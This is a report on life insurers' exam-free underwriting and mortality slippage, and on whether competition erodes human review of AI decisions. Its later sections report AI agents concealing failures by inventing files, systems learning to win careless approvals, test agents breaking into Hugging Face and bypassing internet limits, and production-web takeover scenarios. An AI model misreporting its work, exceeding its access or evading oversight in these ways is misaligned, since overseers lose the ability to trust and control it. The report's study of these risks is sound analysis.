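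The first programmes began in 2012, and most followed in 2017 and 2018. The pandemic then made exams difficult, so insurers offered larger policies without them as a temporary measure. They kept the higher limits afterwards, and Seeman and Goehrke describe other insurers raising theirs to keep up. By 2024, the average maximum policy without an exam was $2.5 million.

Insurers have been slower to remove the underwriter. Munich Re's insurers processed an average of 11 percent of cases with no human review in 2024, and predicted that 49 percent of their business would need none by 2030. Some expected a shortage of underwriters to push them towards automation, while others pointed to the work needed to obtain new data and redesign applications. According to Munich Re's *EHRs in Focus*, over 80 percent of insurers planned to let software make decisions from electronic health records, but fewer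 than half of that group expected to do so within two years.

### How insurers measure the extra deaths

Mortality slippage is the increase in expected deaths that results from lighter underwriting. Insurers estimate it by fully underwriting a sample of applicants and comparing the results with the accelerated decisions. In a random holdout, the insurer selects applicants who would have skipped the exam and requires them to take it before being offered a policy. In a post-issue audit, it sells the policy first and then checks the customer's medical records.

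Suppose an insurer puts 100 applicants in its best class and then fully underwrites all of them. It finds that 90 belong there, 8 belong in a class with 1.5 times the expected deaths, and 2 should have been refused because their expected deaths are 5 times as high. If each person who belongs in the best class counts as 1, the group's expected deaths total 90 + 12 + 10, or 112 instead of 100, so slippage is 12 percent.

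The 2 people who should have been refused account for two-thirds of that slippage. If their risk were 3 times that of the best class instead of 5 times, the estimate would fall to 8 percent. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting and mortality slippage in the Canadian life insurance market* warns that results are highly sensitive to this assumption. PartnerRe's *Surprise Findings* explains that the true figure is hard to find because insurers don't track the people they refuse.

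Another weakness of holdouts is that applicants can withdraw. Someone who has lied about smoking may do so when the insurer asks for a urine sample. If the two people in the example who deserved refusal both withdrew, estimated slippage would drop from 12 to about 4 percent. In Munich Re's 2022 survey, an average of 10 percent of people selected for holdouts withdrew. But holdouts can also reduce slippage, because applicants and agents who know that a test is possible may answer more truthfully.

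These checks are mostly voluntary human review of a small sample. In Gen Re's survey, 59 percent of insurers used random holdouts, and those that could estimate the share applied them to an average of 9 percent of applications. At $250 per exam, that would cost about $22 per application, compared with $250 if everyone were examined. The insurer can use the sample to find weaknesses in its rules, but not to correct mistakes outside the sample.

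Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, recommend that experienced underwriters do the checking. They advise insurers to review many cases at first, even all of them during a pilot, and fewer once they are comfortable with the results. An insurer that follows this advice plans from the start to reduce human review.

### Who ends up in the wrong class

Seeman and Herzog analysed audits of more than 33,000 people in 30 American programmes between 2013 and 2023. The accelerated process gave the same risk class as full underwriting, or its closest substitute, in 81 percent of cases. Estimated slippage was 12 percent in holdouts and 15 percent in post-issue audits.

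Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* reports that 86 percent of audited cases were in the right class, compared with 77 percent of holdouts. But the mistakes that audits found were more serious, because doctors' records can show a disease or drug problem that would have led the insurer to refuse the applicant. Holdouts mostly found smaller errors, such as an understated weight, and much more often found people whom the accelerated process had put in a worse class than they belonged in.

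Slippage also varied between groups:

- It was more than 25 percent higher for men than for women.
- It rose with age, because the exam finds more in older people.
- It fell as policies got larger.
- It was nearly 1.8 times as high for term policies, which cover a fixed number of years, as for permanent ones.

The lower slippage on large policies may mean that underwriters help, since insurers use more human review for these policies. But insurers also demand more data for them, and the customers differ, so Seeman and Herzog don't attribute the result to any one of these causes.

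Tobacco use is particularly hard to detect without the exam. About 40 percent of the confirmed tobacco users in the study had not disclosed their habit. Insurers' laboratories routinely test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, but doctors often don't test for it and may not know that a patient smokes.

Other surveys give similar estimates of slippage. PartnerRe found an average of about 13 percent, with a range from 4 to 25 percent. Two-thirds of the insurers Gen Re surveyed put theirs between 6 and 15 percent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because many insurers use the same methods and have the same gaps in their data.

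Most of this evidence also comes from reinsurers, which have a commercial interest in the programmes. A Society of Actuaries survey lists the growth of accelerated underwriting among the reasons that American reinsurance of individual life policies increased in 2024, so reinsurers have a reason to make slippage look manageable. But they also have a reason to warn about it, because they pay some of the resulting claims and sell help with reducing them. Their estimates could be biased in either direction, and independent ones would be more convincing.

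### When extra sales pay for extra deaths

In *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting* (2026), Hu and Kocisak of the reinsurer RGA compare slippage to the cost of a sales promotion. They argue that an insurer can reasonably accept more deaths if easier applications bring in enough profitable business.

Suppose an insurer expects to pay $4,000 in claims on an average policy, in today's money, and makes a profit of $600. Skipping the exam saves $250, but if slippage is 10 percent, claims rise by $400 and the profit falls to $450. The insurer then has to sell a third more policies to earn as much as it did with the exam, or about 1,333 for every 1,000 it sold before.

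If sales don't grow, the insurer gains only if slippage stays below 6.25 percent, the point at which the extra claims cancel out the $250 saved by skipping the exam. The result also depends on the applicant's expected claims. For a young applicant with expected claims of $1,500, slippage of 10 percent costs only $150, so the insurer gains even without extra sales. For an older applicant with expected claims of $10,000, the same slippage costs $1,000. That would turn a profit of $600 into a loss of $150, and selling more of these policies would increase the total loss. This helps explain why about a third of the programmes in Munich Re's 2024 survey offered their largest policies only to younger people.

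The $250 saving is an assumption, and probably a generous one. Insurers in PartnerRe's survey reported underwriting costs averaging $323 per application and ranging from $111 to $564, but they didn't all count the same expenses.

Some evidence suggests that speed helps sales. In Gen Re's survey, the median time to a decision was 7 days with accelerated underwriting and 22 days without it. Approved applicants were also more likely to buy if they had come through a faster route, as the table above shows. But those applicants were probably younger and healthier, and fewer of them would have received a higher price than they expected. Munich Re found that the insurers that accelerated the most applicants had the lowest purchase rates, partly because many of them sold directly to consumers instead of through agents.

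An insurer may have to drop the exam even if total sales don't grow. Suppose two insurers each sell 1,000 policies at a profit of $600. One drops the exam and takes 400 customers from the other. Its profit falls to $450 per policy, but it makes $630,000 on 1,400 policies, while its rival makes $360,000. If the rival drops the exam too and wins its customers back, each insurer makes $450,000. That is less than the $600,000 each made at the start, but if only one brought back the exam, it would lose those customers again and make $360,000.

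The two insurers could recover their profit by raising premiums by $150, passing the slippage on to their customers. A third insurer could then keep the exam and offer healthy people a lower price, if enough of them would give blood to save money. Some Canadian insurers offer a similar choice, letting applicants take the exam in the hope of a better rate. Munich Re warns that this could leave the accelerated programme with less healthy customers, a form of adverse selection.

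Araullo reports in *AU gains momentum as insurers tackle mortality and efficiency* that 82 percent of the 38 insurers in Gen Re's 2024 survey had at least partly adopted accelerated underwriting, and another 10 percent planned to. A few had no plans to adopt it, citing slippage, cost and technology.

### Speed now, deaths later

When insurers in Gen Re's 2025 survey named their three main goals for underwriting, 52 percent chose reducing the time to issue a policy, 45 percent chose managing slippage, and 41 percent chose increasing sales. Only 24 percent chose lower costs, and 17 percent chose more consistent decisions. Insurers therefore seem to have adopted these programmes mainly to make buying easier, while trying to keep underwriting errors within limits.

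Applicants and the agents selling to them notice a three-week wait immediately, but extra deaths are much harder to notice. Suppose 10,000 fully underwritten customers would have 10 deaths a year, and slippage of 10 percent adds one. Chance alone commonly moves the yearly total by about three in either direction. By the usual statistical standard, the insurer would need about 400 expected deaths, or 40 years of results, to tell the extra deaths from bad luck. With 100,000 customers, it would need four years.

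Real programmes have also changed their rules and raised their limits over time, so claims from early customers are weak evidence of the risk of recent ones. Seeman and Herzog wrote in 2024 that there were still too few deaths to judge the programmes reliably, partly because their customers were disproportionately young and healthy.

Because of this delay, competition can reward a bad decision for longer. A car lender that approves too many risky borrowers sees many of the defaults within two or three years, but a life insurer can gain customers for a decade before it knows whether it charged them enough. Most insurers use holdouts and audits to get an earlier warning. But 21 percent of those that answered Gen Re's question about pricing said they did not include slippage in their prices.

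### Could better data close the gap?

The main reason to doubt that this loss of accuracy will last is that insurers may eventually learn as much from health records as from an exam. Munich Re tested this by having underwriters assess more than 800 past applications, first without and then with the applicant's electronic health record. With the records, the share of cases that could receive an accelerated decision rose from 68 to 79 percent. The records also led to refusing 4 percent of cases that would otherwise have received an offer and referring another 8 percent to an underwriter.

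Munich Re concluded that the records might bring deaths back to the level expected under full underwriting, and that their value far outweighed their cost. If so, insurers could make faster decisions without slippage. Records may be better than an exam for some conditions, because they can reveal an illness or drug problem that doesn't show up in a blood test. An estimate of slippage only compares accelerated decisions with full underwriting, so it doesn't count the risks that both processes miss.

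But the study measured changes in underwriting decisions, not deaths, and because people read the records, it doesn't show that software could use them equally well. Only about a quarter of the programmes in Munich Re's 2024 survey routinely used health records when deciding on applications. Insurers complained that they often couldn't find a record, or that it was incomplete or hard to use.

Between 2018 and 2024, the share of insurers using medical claims data rose by 77 percentage points and the share using electronic health records rose by 59 points. Yet Seeman and Herzog found that estimated slippage had risen up to 2023, and that among individual programmes with several years of data, more showed a rise than a fall. They suggest that better data may be improving decisions while more applicants learn that they can avoid the tests and answer dishonestly. Tobacco use is especially hard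 to verify from records. In Munich Re's study, 76 percent of the health records included some information about it, but that may be only what the patient told the doctor.

Better data could still make underwriting without the exam as accurate as underwriting with it. Life insurance would then look more like the other cases, in which the faster process was at least as accurate as the slower one. But by then insurers will have been selling policies without the exam for more than a decade, so they did not wait for equal accuracy before adopting the faster process.

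### What regulators ask

The NAIC adopted guidance in August 2024 that advises state regulators on what to look for when they review an accelerated underwriting programme. Its *Life Insurance and Annuities (A) Committee Aug. 15, 2024, Minutes* (2024) include the full text. The guidance doesn't require an exam or a human underwriter, and it sets no limit on slippage.

The guidance suggests checking that an insurer's data are accurate, that its models have a sound actuarial basis, and that the results are not unfairly discriminatory. Insurers should explain a refusal or other unfavourable decision in language a typical consumer can understand. They should correct confirmed mistakes in an applicant's data and help the applicant contact whoever supplied a disputed record. Regulators can ask how an insurer tests its models and what an applicant can do about a bad decision.

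Consumer representatives argued that an explanation such as "low credit score" was too vague to help someone find an error, and proposed that insurers identify the data they used and where it came from. An earlier draft would have required insurers to give applicants all the information behind a decision. The insurers' trade association objected because, it said, some insurers' contracts barred them from disclosing details of algorithms they bought. The final version calls for the reasons and the information behind them, "consistent with applicable state and federal laws".

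Birny Birnbaum, one of the consumer advocates, pointed out a gap in existing law. An insurer might not regard moving someone from accelerated to full underwriting as an unfavourable decision, and so wouldn't have to explain it. New York appears to have addressed this. Its regulator issued a final circular on AI and outside consumer data in underwriting in July 2024, according to NOLHGA (2024), an association of state life insurance guaranty funds. The law firm Locke Lord (2024) describes disclosure duties, apparently from the same circular, that cover both applicants an insurer rejects and those it sends for additional underwriting. The insurer must tell them the reason, whether it relied on specific outside data, and how to have the data checked.

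The NAIC's guidance may not cover every programme that skips the exam, because it defines accelerated underwriting as using AI or machine learning with non-medical data from outside sources. An insurer may fall outside that definition if its underwriters read prescription records and waive the exam without AI or machine learning.

In late 2024, the NAIC disbanded the group that wrote the guidance. It left other groups to add the subject to its handbook for examiners and to oversee insurers' use of AI more broadly. In March 2026, 12 states began testing questions for examining insurers' AI systems. According to the law firm Fenwick, the questions cover how much an insurer uses AI, how it manages the risks, and the details of its high-risk systems and their data. States don't have to use the questions, but Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026)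 notes that a state taking part in the test can require insurers to answer. The NAIC plans to consider adopting a revised version in November 2026.

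## What the cases predict for voluntary human review of AI decisions

Life insurers now waive the medical exam for many applicants, but a person still looks at most applications. Firms in the other cases replaced people to a greater or lesser degree, as the table shows. In home insurance, insurers with better models competed against insurers with worse ones, so that case is only indirectly relevant to human review.

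| Case | Main pressure | Role of law | Time taken | Effect on decision quality | Where people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange specialists | Speed and cost | Several rules rewarded automation | 8 years from the first automatic execution to the end of the specialist | Faster trades but wider spreads | Auctions and trading halts |
| German bond futures | Total cost of trading | Permitted foreign screens | 8 years, with most of the shift in the last two | Cheaper, but trades moved prices more | A few pits for other contracts |
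| High-frequency trading | Speed | Rewarded fast quotes, required automatic risk checks | Most of its US market share by 2009 | Lower trading costs overall, despite sniping | Designing strategies and setting limits |
| Fund management | Fees | Favoured low fees | About 50 years to reach half of US fund assets | Better returns after fees, without better predictions | Active funds, especially for bonds |
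| Mortgages | Accuracy, volume and the two main buyers | Mostly permitted, later required scoring for FHA loans | 7 years to reach two-thirds of new loans | Much better prediction of default | Applications the software refers |
| Car loans | Accuracy and cost | Permitted | Still incomplete | Fewer defaults at one lender, possibly more at others in the pandemic | Doubtful applications and dealers' requests |
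| Car insurance | Adverse selection | Required published formulas, banned some data | Fast for credit scores, still partial for driving data after 20 years | Better prediction of claims | Designing formulas, advising customers, assessing claims |
| Home insurance | Adverse selection | Limited prices and the use of models | About 6 years for wildfire ratings to reach two-thirds of the market | Better only with a good model | State review of pricing |
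| Life insurance | Speed for applicants | Permitted | Over 12 years, still incomplete | About 12 to 15 percent more expected deaths | Most applications, and audits |

No law required these firms to dismiss the people who made their decisions, though several rules favored firms that relied on them less. The methods that replaced people weren't always more accurate, either. Mortgage software predicted defaults far better than underwriters did, but life insurers knowingly accepted more deaths among the people they insured, and bond traders moved to electronic trading even though each trade shifted the price more there.

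The nine cases are a biased sample, because in each one machines took over a lot of the work. Large commercial loans might be different. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Loan Officers*, some are so big and complicated that several banks have to put them together. People still negotiate these loans.

### Jobs in underwriting, lending and securities

Official American figures show no collapse in employment. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to each occupation, including *Securities, Commodities, and Financial Services Sales Agents*.

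| Occupation | Jobs | Projection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance underwriters | 125,500 (2023) | 122,500 (2033) | −2% |
| Loan officers | 283,000 (2025) | 286,000 (2035) | +1% |
| Securities, commodities and financial services sales agents | 514,500 (2024) | 531,600 (2034) | +3% |

The three projections start in different years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' newer projection for underwriters is a steeper decline of about 4 percent from 2025 to 2035. The last row is the closest official category to securities traders, but it also includes brokers and others who sell investments. *Browse by Industry*, part of the government's O*NET database of occupations, lists slower than average growth for this group from 2025 to 2035. In September 2026, 18 years after the last specialist, the securities and investment industry as a whole employed about 1.17 million people, according to the bureau's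 preliminary count.

These totals are a poor measure of who makes decisions. Loan officers also find customers, explain products and collect documents. If software decides half of a lender's applications while the number of applications doubles, people decide as many as before, even though their share has halved. The projection for loan officers also reflects the closure of bank branches, which has little to do with underwriting.

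Among neighbouring jobs, O*NET projects declines for loan clerks, brokerage clerks and insurance claims clerks, who process individual cases. It projects much faster growth than average for actuaries, who build the formulas that price whole groups of customers. This fits the pattern in car insurance, where people stopped setting individual prices and worked on the formula instead.

### When competition displaced people

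Competition removed people fastest where decisions were frequent. A firm that uses people pays for their time on every decision, and that cost matters more for a trade that earns a few dollars than for a mortgage that earns thousands. The cost of human review hardly matters for a pricing formula that a regulator reviews once and an insurer applies to a million drivers.

How quickly people could measure results also mattered. A bond trader could compare two exchanges' fees in a minute, but fund investors would have needed centuries of returns to be sure that one manager was worse than an index. Measurement alone wasn't enough to replace people, though. The car lender that randomly assigned applications to people or software kept its underwriters for years while its own data showed what they cost.

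Customers or their orders also had to be free to move. Brokers could redirect orders overnight, and bond traders left London within months. Car insurance customers often kept their insurer even when switching would have saved them hundreds of dollars, which gave State Farm time to improve its pricing.

The last condition is that using people had a drawback that someone noticed at once, while the benefit was rare or went to somebody else. Life insurance applicants notice a three-week wait, but the insurer needs years to notice extra deaths. When the New York Stock Exchange closed its floor in 2020, investors paid wider spreads, but the exchange lost almost no business. When a home insurer drops a sound house because of a bad photograph, the owner bears most of the loss.

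Slow measurement can therefore protect human decision-makers or help displace them. It protected stock pickers whose judgment wasn't worth its price, and it allowed life insurers to replace a more accurate process with a less accurate one. The outcome seems to depend on what customers can see. Fund investors didn't notice the cost of the human manager, but the cost of human underwriting was most of what insurance applicants noticed.

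A person who approves every ordinary share trade meets all these conditions for displacement, while someone who checks twenty commercial loans a month meets few of them. But these conditions come from the same nine cases they explain, so they still need testing on other cases.

### How the forecasters argue

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies will hand decisions to AI for several reasons. AI will eventually make better and faster choices about investments, supplies and budgets, so a company that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind. A company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power but needs years to train an expert. Employers must pay taxes and follow labour rules when they employ people, but face few equivalents when they use AI. And a company that expects to automate a task will stop training people to do it, which makes automation harder to avoid.

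The first reason is a prediction about future systems, and it concerns strict oversight, so it does not rule out lighter forms of review. The second has good support in the mortgage case, where lenders adopted software during a refinancing boom because it could take on extra work immediately. The third is less convincing in finance, where insurers must file their formulas and brokers must install automatic limits.

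This prediction is one step in the paper's larger argument that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, and that this protection will weaken as AI replaces workers. If many companies kept human review, that wouldn't refute the argument, because a company can keep a few reviewers and still employ far fewer workers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a sequence in which each step makes the next harder to avoid. Managers who don't let AI guide their decisions lose to those who do. AI then speeds up business until people can't follow it, so companies need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. Each step saves time or money, so this can happen without anyone intending it.

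The trading cases support the middle of this sequence. Once some market makers could update their prices in milliseconds, the others had to do the same, and no person could approve each price. Car lending supports the end of it, because lenders that had given up their underwriters couldn't quickly rebuild that capacity during the pandemic. But lending didn't speed up in the same self-reinforcing way, because a borrower gains little from getting a decision in a millisecond instead of a minute. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the pace of trading will spread to management in general.

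The "production web" applies the argument to whole companies. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described it in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes it among its scenarios. In this scenario, companies first buy software that advises managers, then replace the managers with it because automated companies decide faster. These companies increasingly trade with each other. Their owners and regulators can no longer tell whether what they produce serves people, and any company that slows down to find out loses business. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live.

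A scenario can show how such an outcome might come about, but not how likely it is. This one depends on automated companies continuing to find customers when fewer decisions involve people, and on governments not intervening. The nine cases offer no precedent for that. Regulators slowed or redirected automation several times, for instance by halting markets after large falls in share prices.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives an economic explanation of why human supervision might not last. In its model, the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result falls much less because checking takes human time. AI can therefore do a growing amount of work that people can't afford to check.

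Suppose AI produces a credit analysis for $100 and a person checks it for $50. Checking makes up a third of the total cost. If the AI's cost falls to $1, checking makes up 98 percent, even though the reviewer works as quickly as before. A firm that skips the check could then offer the analysis for about a fiftieth of what it costs a rival that keeps the check.

But that comparison matters only if customers are buying credit analyses. If the analysis supports a $1 million loan, the $50 check costs 0.005 percent of the amount borrowed. The falling cost of AI may pressure businesses to cut human review if they sell the output itself, such as reports or computer code, but have little effect on review where the output is a small part of the product.

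Catalini and colleagues add two reasons to expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. Firms automate the junior work through which people used to become experts. The remaining experts also record what they know in data that trains their replacements. As evidence for the first reason, the paper cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, which found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline is consistent with the first reason, but it will take years to learn whether it leads to a shortage of senior reviewers.

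Human supervision is unstable in the model because of its assumptions about costs, and the paper describes ways to change those costs. Tools could summarise what an AI system did so that an expert can check it faster. Simulated practice could train people who no longer get junior jobs. Developers could make systems fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody is checking. Catalini and colleagues also expect reliable checking to become one of a company's most defensible advantages, because customers will pay for results that someone guarantees. They therefore predict that firms will face pressure to drop review, but that some will profit from keeping it.

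### What a reviewer has to catch

Review pays for itself when e × d × L is greater than c, where e is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, d is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches, L is the firm's loss from each mistake, and c is the cost of reviewing a decision. This holds as long as the reviewer rarely overturns good decisions.

Suppose 1 percent of a lender's approvals are mistakes, each mistake costs $10,400 and each review costs $15. Reviewers then have to catch about one in seven mistakes for the reviews to cover their cost. That isn't a high standard, but the underwriters in Freddie Mac's comparison would have failed it.

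A firm can lower the standard by reviewing only some cases. Suppose the lender approves 1,000 loans and has a reviewer check the 100 that the software rates least certain, at a total cost of $1,500. If those 100 contain five of the ten mistakes, the reviewer needs to catch only one, which saves $10,400, to cover that cost. A rival that drops this reviewer saves only $1.50 per loan, too little to attract many borrowers. A rival can much more easily undercut a lender whose human deciders cost $180 more per loan than software.

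The history of human deciders doesn't extend directly to reviewers, mainly because competition removed people who added a large cost to every decision, while a reviewer who checks only doubtful cases adds very little. But selective review works only if the software flags the cases it is likely to get wrong. In the pandemic, models trained on earlier loans may have given high confidence scores to predictions about borrowers whose jobs were about to disappear. Also reviewing a random sample, as many life insurers do, would at least reveal this kind of error.

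Better software also weakens the case for review. If only one approval in 1,000 is wrong, even perfect review of every loan saves an average of $10.40 per loan and costs $15, so the firm is right to stop reviewing. The forecasters worry about mistakes that are rare but enormous, or that mostly harm someone other than the firm.

### Who pays for a rare disaster

The chance of preventing a rare disaster can justify a lot of review. Knight Capital lost over $460 million in one morning, so a review team costing $1 million a year would have paid for itself if it prevented one such loss every 460 years. But that assumes the team would have acted on the warnings that Knight's staff missed.

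A firm has less reason to prevent a disaster that it couldn't pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 million uses an AI system with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, and human review would remove that risk for $2 million a year. Review would save society an average of $5 million a year, but the company can lose no more than $100 million, so review would save the company an average of only $1 million a year. The company therefore does better without review, even if it has no competitors.

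Mandatory liability insurance could change this. If the company had to insure against the full damage, the insurer would charge at least $5 million a year without review, so paying for the reviewer would save the company money. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms bear such risks, along with incident reports and records of what AI systems do, so that insurers can price the risks. Without these measures, their model predicts that firms will profit from unchecked AI while other people bear the losses.

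Company law gives directors another reason to keep people involved. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, notes that American corporate boards must consist of natural persons, and that a large company may have to monitor whether it complies with the law. His example is tax software that reads new tax rules and updates its own advice. The board might have to decide whether human tax specialists should check the updates.

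But Fagan argues that directors could probably stop requiring those checks once the software was better than the specialists. They would only have to make sure it stayed better, just as nobody expects an accountant to redo a calculator's sums. On this view, the law would still require a person at the top of the company, but it would not require anyone to read individual decisions. Other scholars disagree about how far boards can delegate, and Fagan cites Katja Langenbucher's view that directors must retain some discretion to overrule the AI.

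Concern for reputation can also give firms a reason to review decisions, but mainly where customers notice mistakes and can connect them to the firm. A lender that wrongly refuses someone may lose a customer and get a complaint. But the applicant often can't tell that the refusal was a mistake, so concern for reputation gives a lender less reason to protect borrowers than it gives a trading company to prevent a public system failure.

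### When review becomes empty

A firm can keep its reviewers and still lose most of their value as their attention and skills fade. Mitchell and colleagues trace this problem to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described it in 1983 among operators of industrial control rooms. As automation improves, failures become rarer and operators become less prepared to handle them.

A paper published in August 2026 reports that experienced programmers who supervise AI agents take shortcuts. Some trust that an agent will do what its plan says, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. An agent can also conceal a failure, for instance by inventing a file it couldn't find, so the reviewer has to check both the work and the agent's account of it.

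Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human approvals or use those approvals to measure success. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because its summary is short and confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can teach the system to write more such summaries, which makes careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens.

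In the formula above, fatigue reduces d, the share of mistakes the reviewer catches. The firm may not notice, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong for a month looks the same as one who has stopped reading. Better software makes the problem worse by making real mistakes rarer. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bastani and Cachon, which found that as AI becomes more reliable, giving people enough incentive to oversee it well becomes prohibitively expensive.

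A firm can test its reviewers by planting known mistakes, one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose. Suppose a lender adds 50 bad applications to a reviewer's files and the reviewer catches five. The detection rate is about 10 percent, below the 14 percent required in the earlier example. The lender can then give the reviewer fewer files, move them to another task for a while, or end the review.

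It would also help if reviewers wrote down their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, did some cases without AI, and had no targets for the number of files they finish. Reviewers should not benefit when the firm approves a decision. The car lender's underwriters had this conflict of interest because they earned a commission on every loan they won.

Most of these remedies take time, and some involve surveillance of employees, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder. A rival with a token reviewer can advertise human oversight at a fraction of the price, and customers can rarely tell the difference. Competition may therefore reduce the quality of review long before it removes the reviewer.

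Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect that adapting to agents will be harder, but it applies less to loan or insurance applications, where the reviewer sees one recommendation and has time to study the file.

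### What lenders and insurers do now

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics said that most lending firms use software that recommends a decision, and that a loan officer considers the recommendation along with the applicant's finances before deciding. Software may handle simple consumer loans by itself. At some small banks and credit unions, loan officers still underwrite loans without software.

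A person is still involved in nearly nine out of ten life insurance applications, according to the Gen Re survey. But the reasons insurers gave for automating slowly, such as the work of obtaining new data, are practical obstacles that firms can remove, and they don't suggest a lasting preference for human judgment.

These figures cover automated underwriting of all kinds, much of it based on rules and ordinary statistics, so they don't show how firms supervise language models. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* still described human approval of each output as the default for language models. In trading, firms that let software send orders already rely on limits set in advance, and a language model that chose the orders would have to work within them.

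Programming is further along in reducing human review. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention that Goldman Sachs, a bank with a large trading business, uses an AI agent called Devin to write software, and cite press reports that such an agent lets one senior engineer do the work of a team of five. If so, a person is still responsible for the work, but there is five times as much of it to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Anthropic, an AI developer, that presents its programming tool's automatic mode as "a safer way to skip permissions". Users had been approving so many requests that they stopped paying attention to them, and Anthropic's solution was to require fewer human approvals.

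### Pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers face this pressure even more strongly, because they compete to release better models and can choose to slow down. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous AI capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The company gave up a voluntary restraint because rivals might not share it, which is close to what the forecast predicts.

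Events that summer pointed the other way. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

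In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The company paused most work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

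These pauses show that a company can stop profitable work despite fierce competition when it fears a disaster it would be held responsible for. They are weaker evidence that it would keep paying for routine review, because they followed visible incidents and the August pauses lasted only weeks. The two rivals also slowed down at about the same time, which limited how much either could lose to the other.

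Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that countries can sustain voluntary pauses, because each would suspect the others of continuing in secret. Companies face a similar problem, since outsiders can't easily check what a developer is training. An agreement to pause would be more stable if independent inspectors could verify compliance.

Verification may not be enough if each firm gains by breaking the agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this problem for layoffs. Suppose automating a job saves a firm $42,000 a year, but the displaced worker's lost spending costs the industry $21,000 in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only $2,100 of that loss. Before installation costs, it gains $39,900, while the industry as a whole gains only $21,000. Whatever the others do, each firm automates more jobs than would be best for all ten together, so a voluntary agreement would not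 hold without enforcement. A tax of $18,900 per automated job would make each firm take account of the whole loss.

The model is about jobs, but its reasoning also applies to human review when most of the benefit of review goes to people outside the firm, though not when the reviewer prevents the firm's own losses. Firms in the model also choose only once, whereas companies that deal with each other for years can sometimes sustain an agreement by threatening to abandon it if a rival cheats. This gets harder as the number of companies grows.

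### European duties to keep a person involved

A law can solve the problem by making every competitor pay for review. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and of systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the firms that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the requirements, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to trust the system, and override its results.

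The Act doesn't require a person to approve each loan or policy. A firm could comply by having one trained employee monitor thousands of decisions and intervene in a few. The oversight duty for credit and insurance also doesn't cover car insurance, home insurance or loans to companies. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a lender that follows the rules bears a cost its rivals can avoid.

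An older EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

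Review on request is cheap. If a lender refuses 1,000 applicants and 20 ask for a human review at $60 each, the reviews cost $1,200 in total, or $1.20 per refusal. But it helps only people who know that something may have gone wrong and ask for a review, as with appeals against decisions based on misleading aerial photographs.

The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a bank employee makes the final decision but almost always follows the score.

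This ruling addresses empty review more directly than a rule that only requires a person to be present. Courts must still decide how strongly a lender relied on a score, and a firm can document a human decision that was made with little thought. Regulators could adopt Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion of planting mistakes and ask firms to prove that their reviewers find some of them.

A company can't avoid these laws by moving its headquarters abroad. The GDPR covers foreign firms that offer services to people in the EU, and the AI Act covers foreign firms whose systems produce results used there. An American lender that scores German borrowers has to comply just as a German bank does, if regulators can enforce the rules against it.

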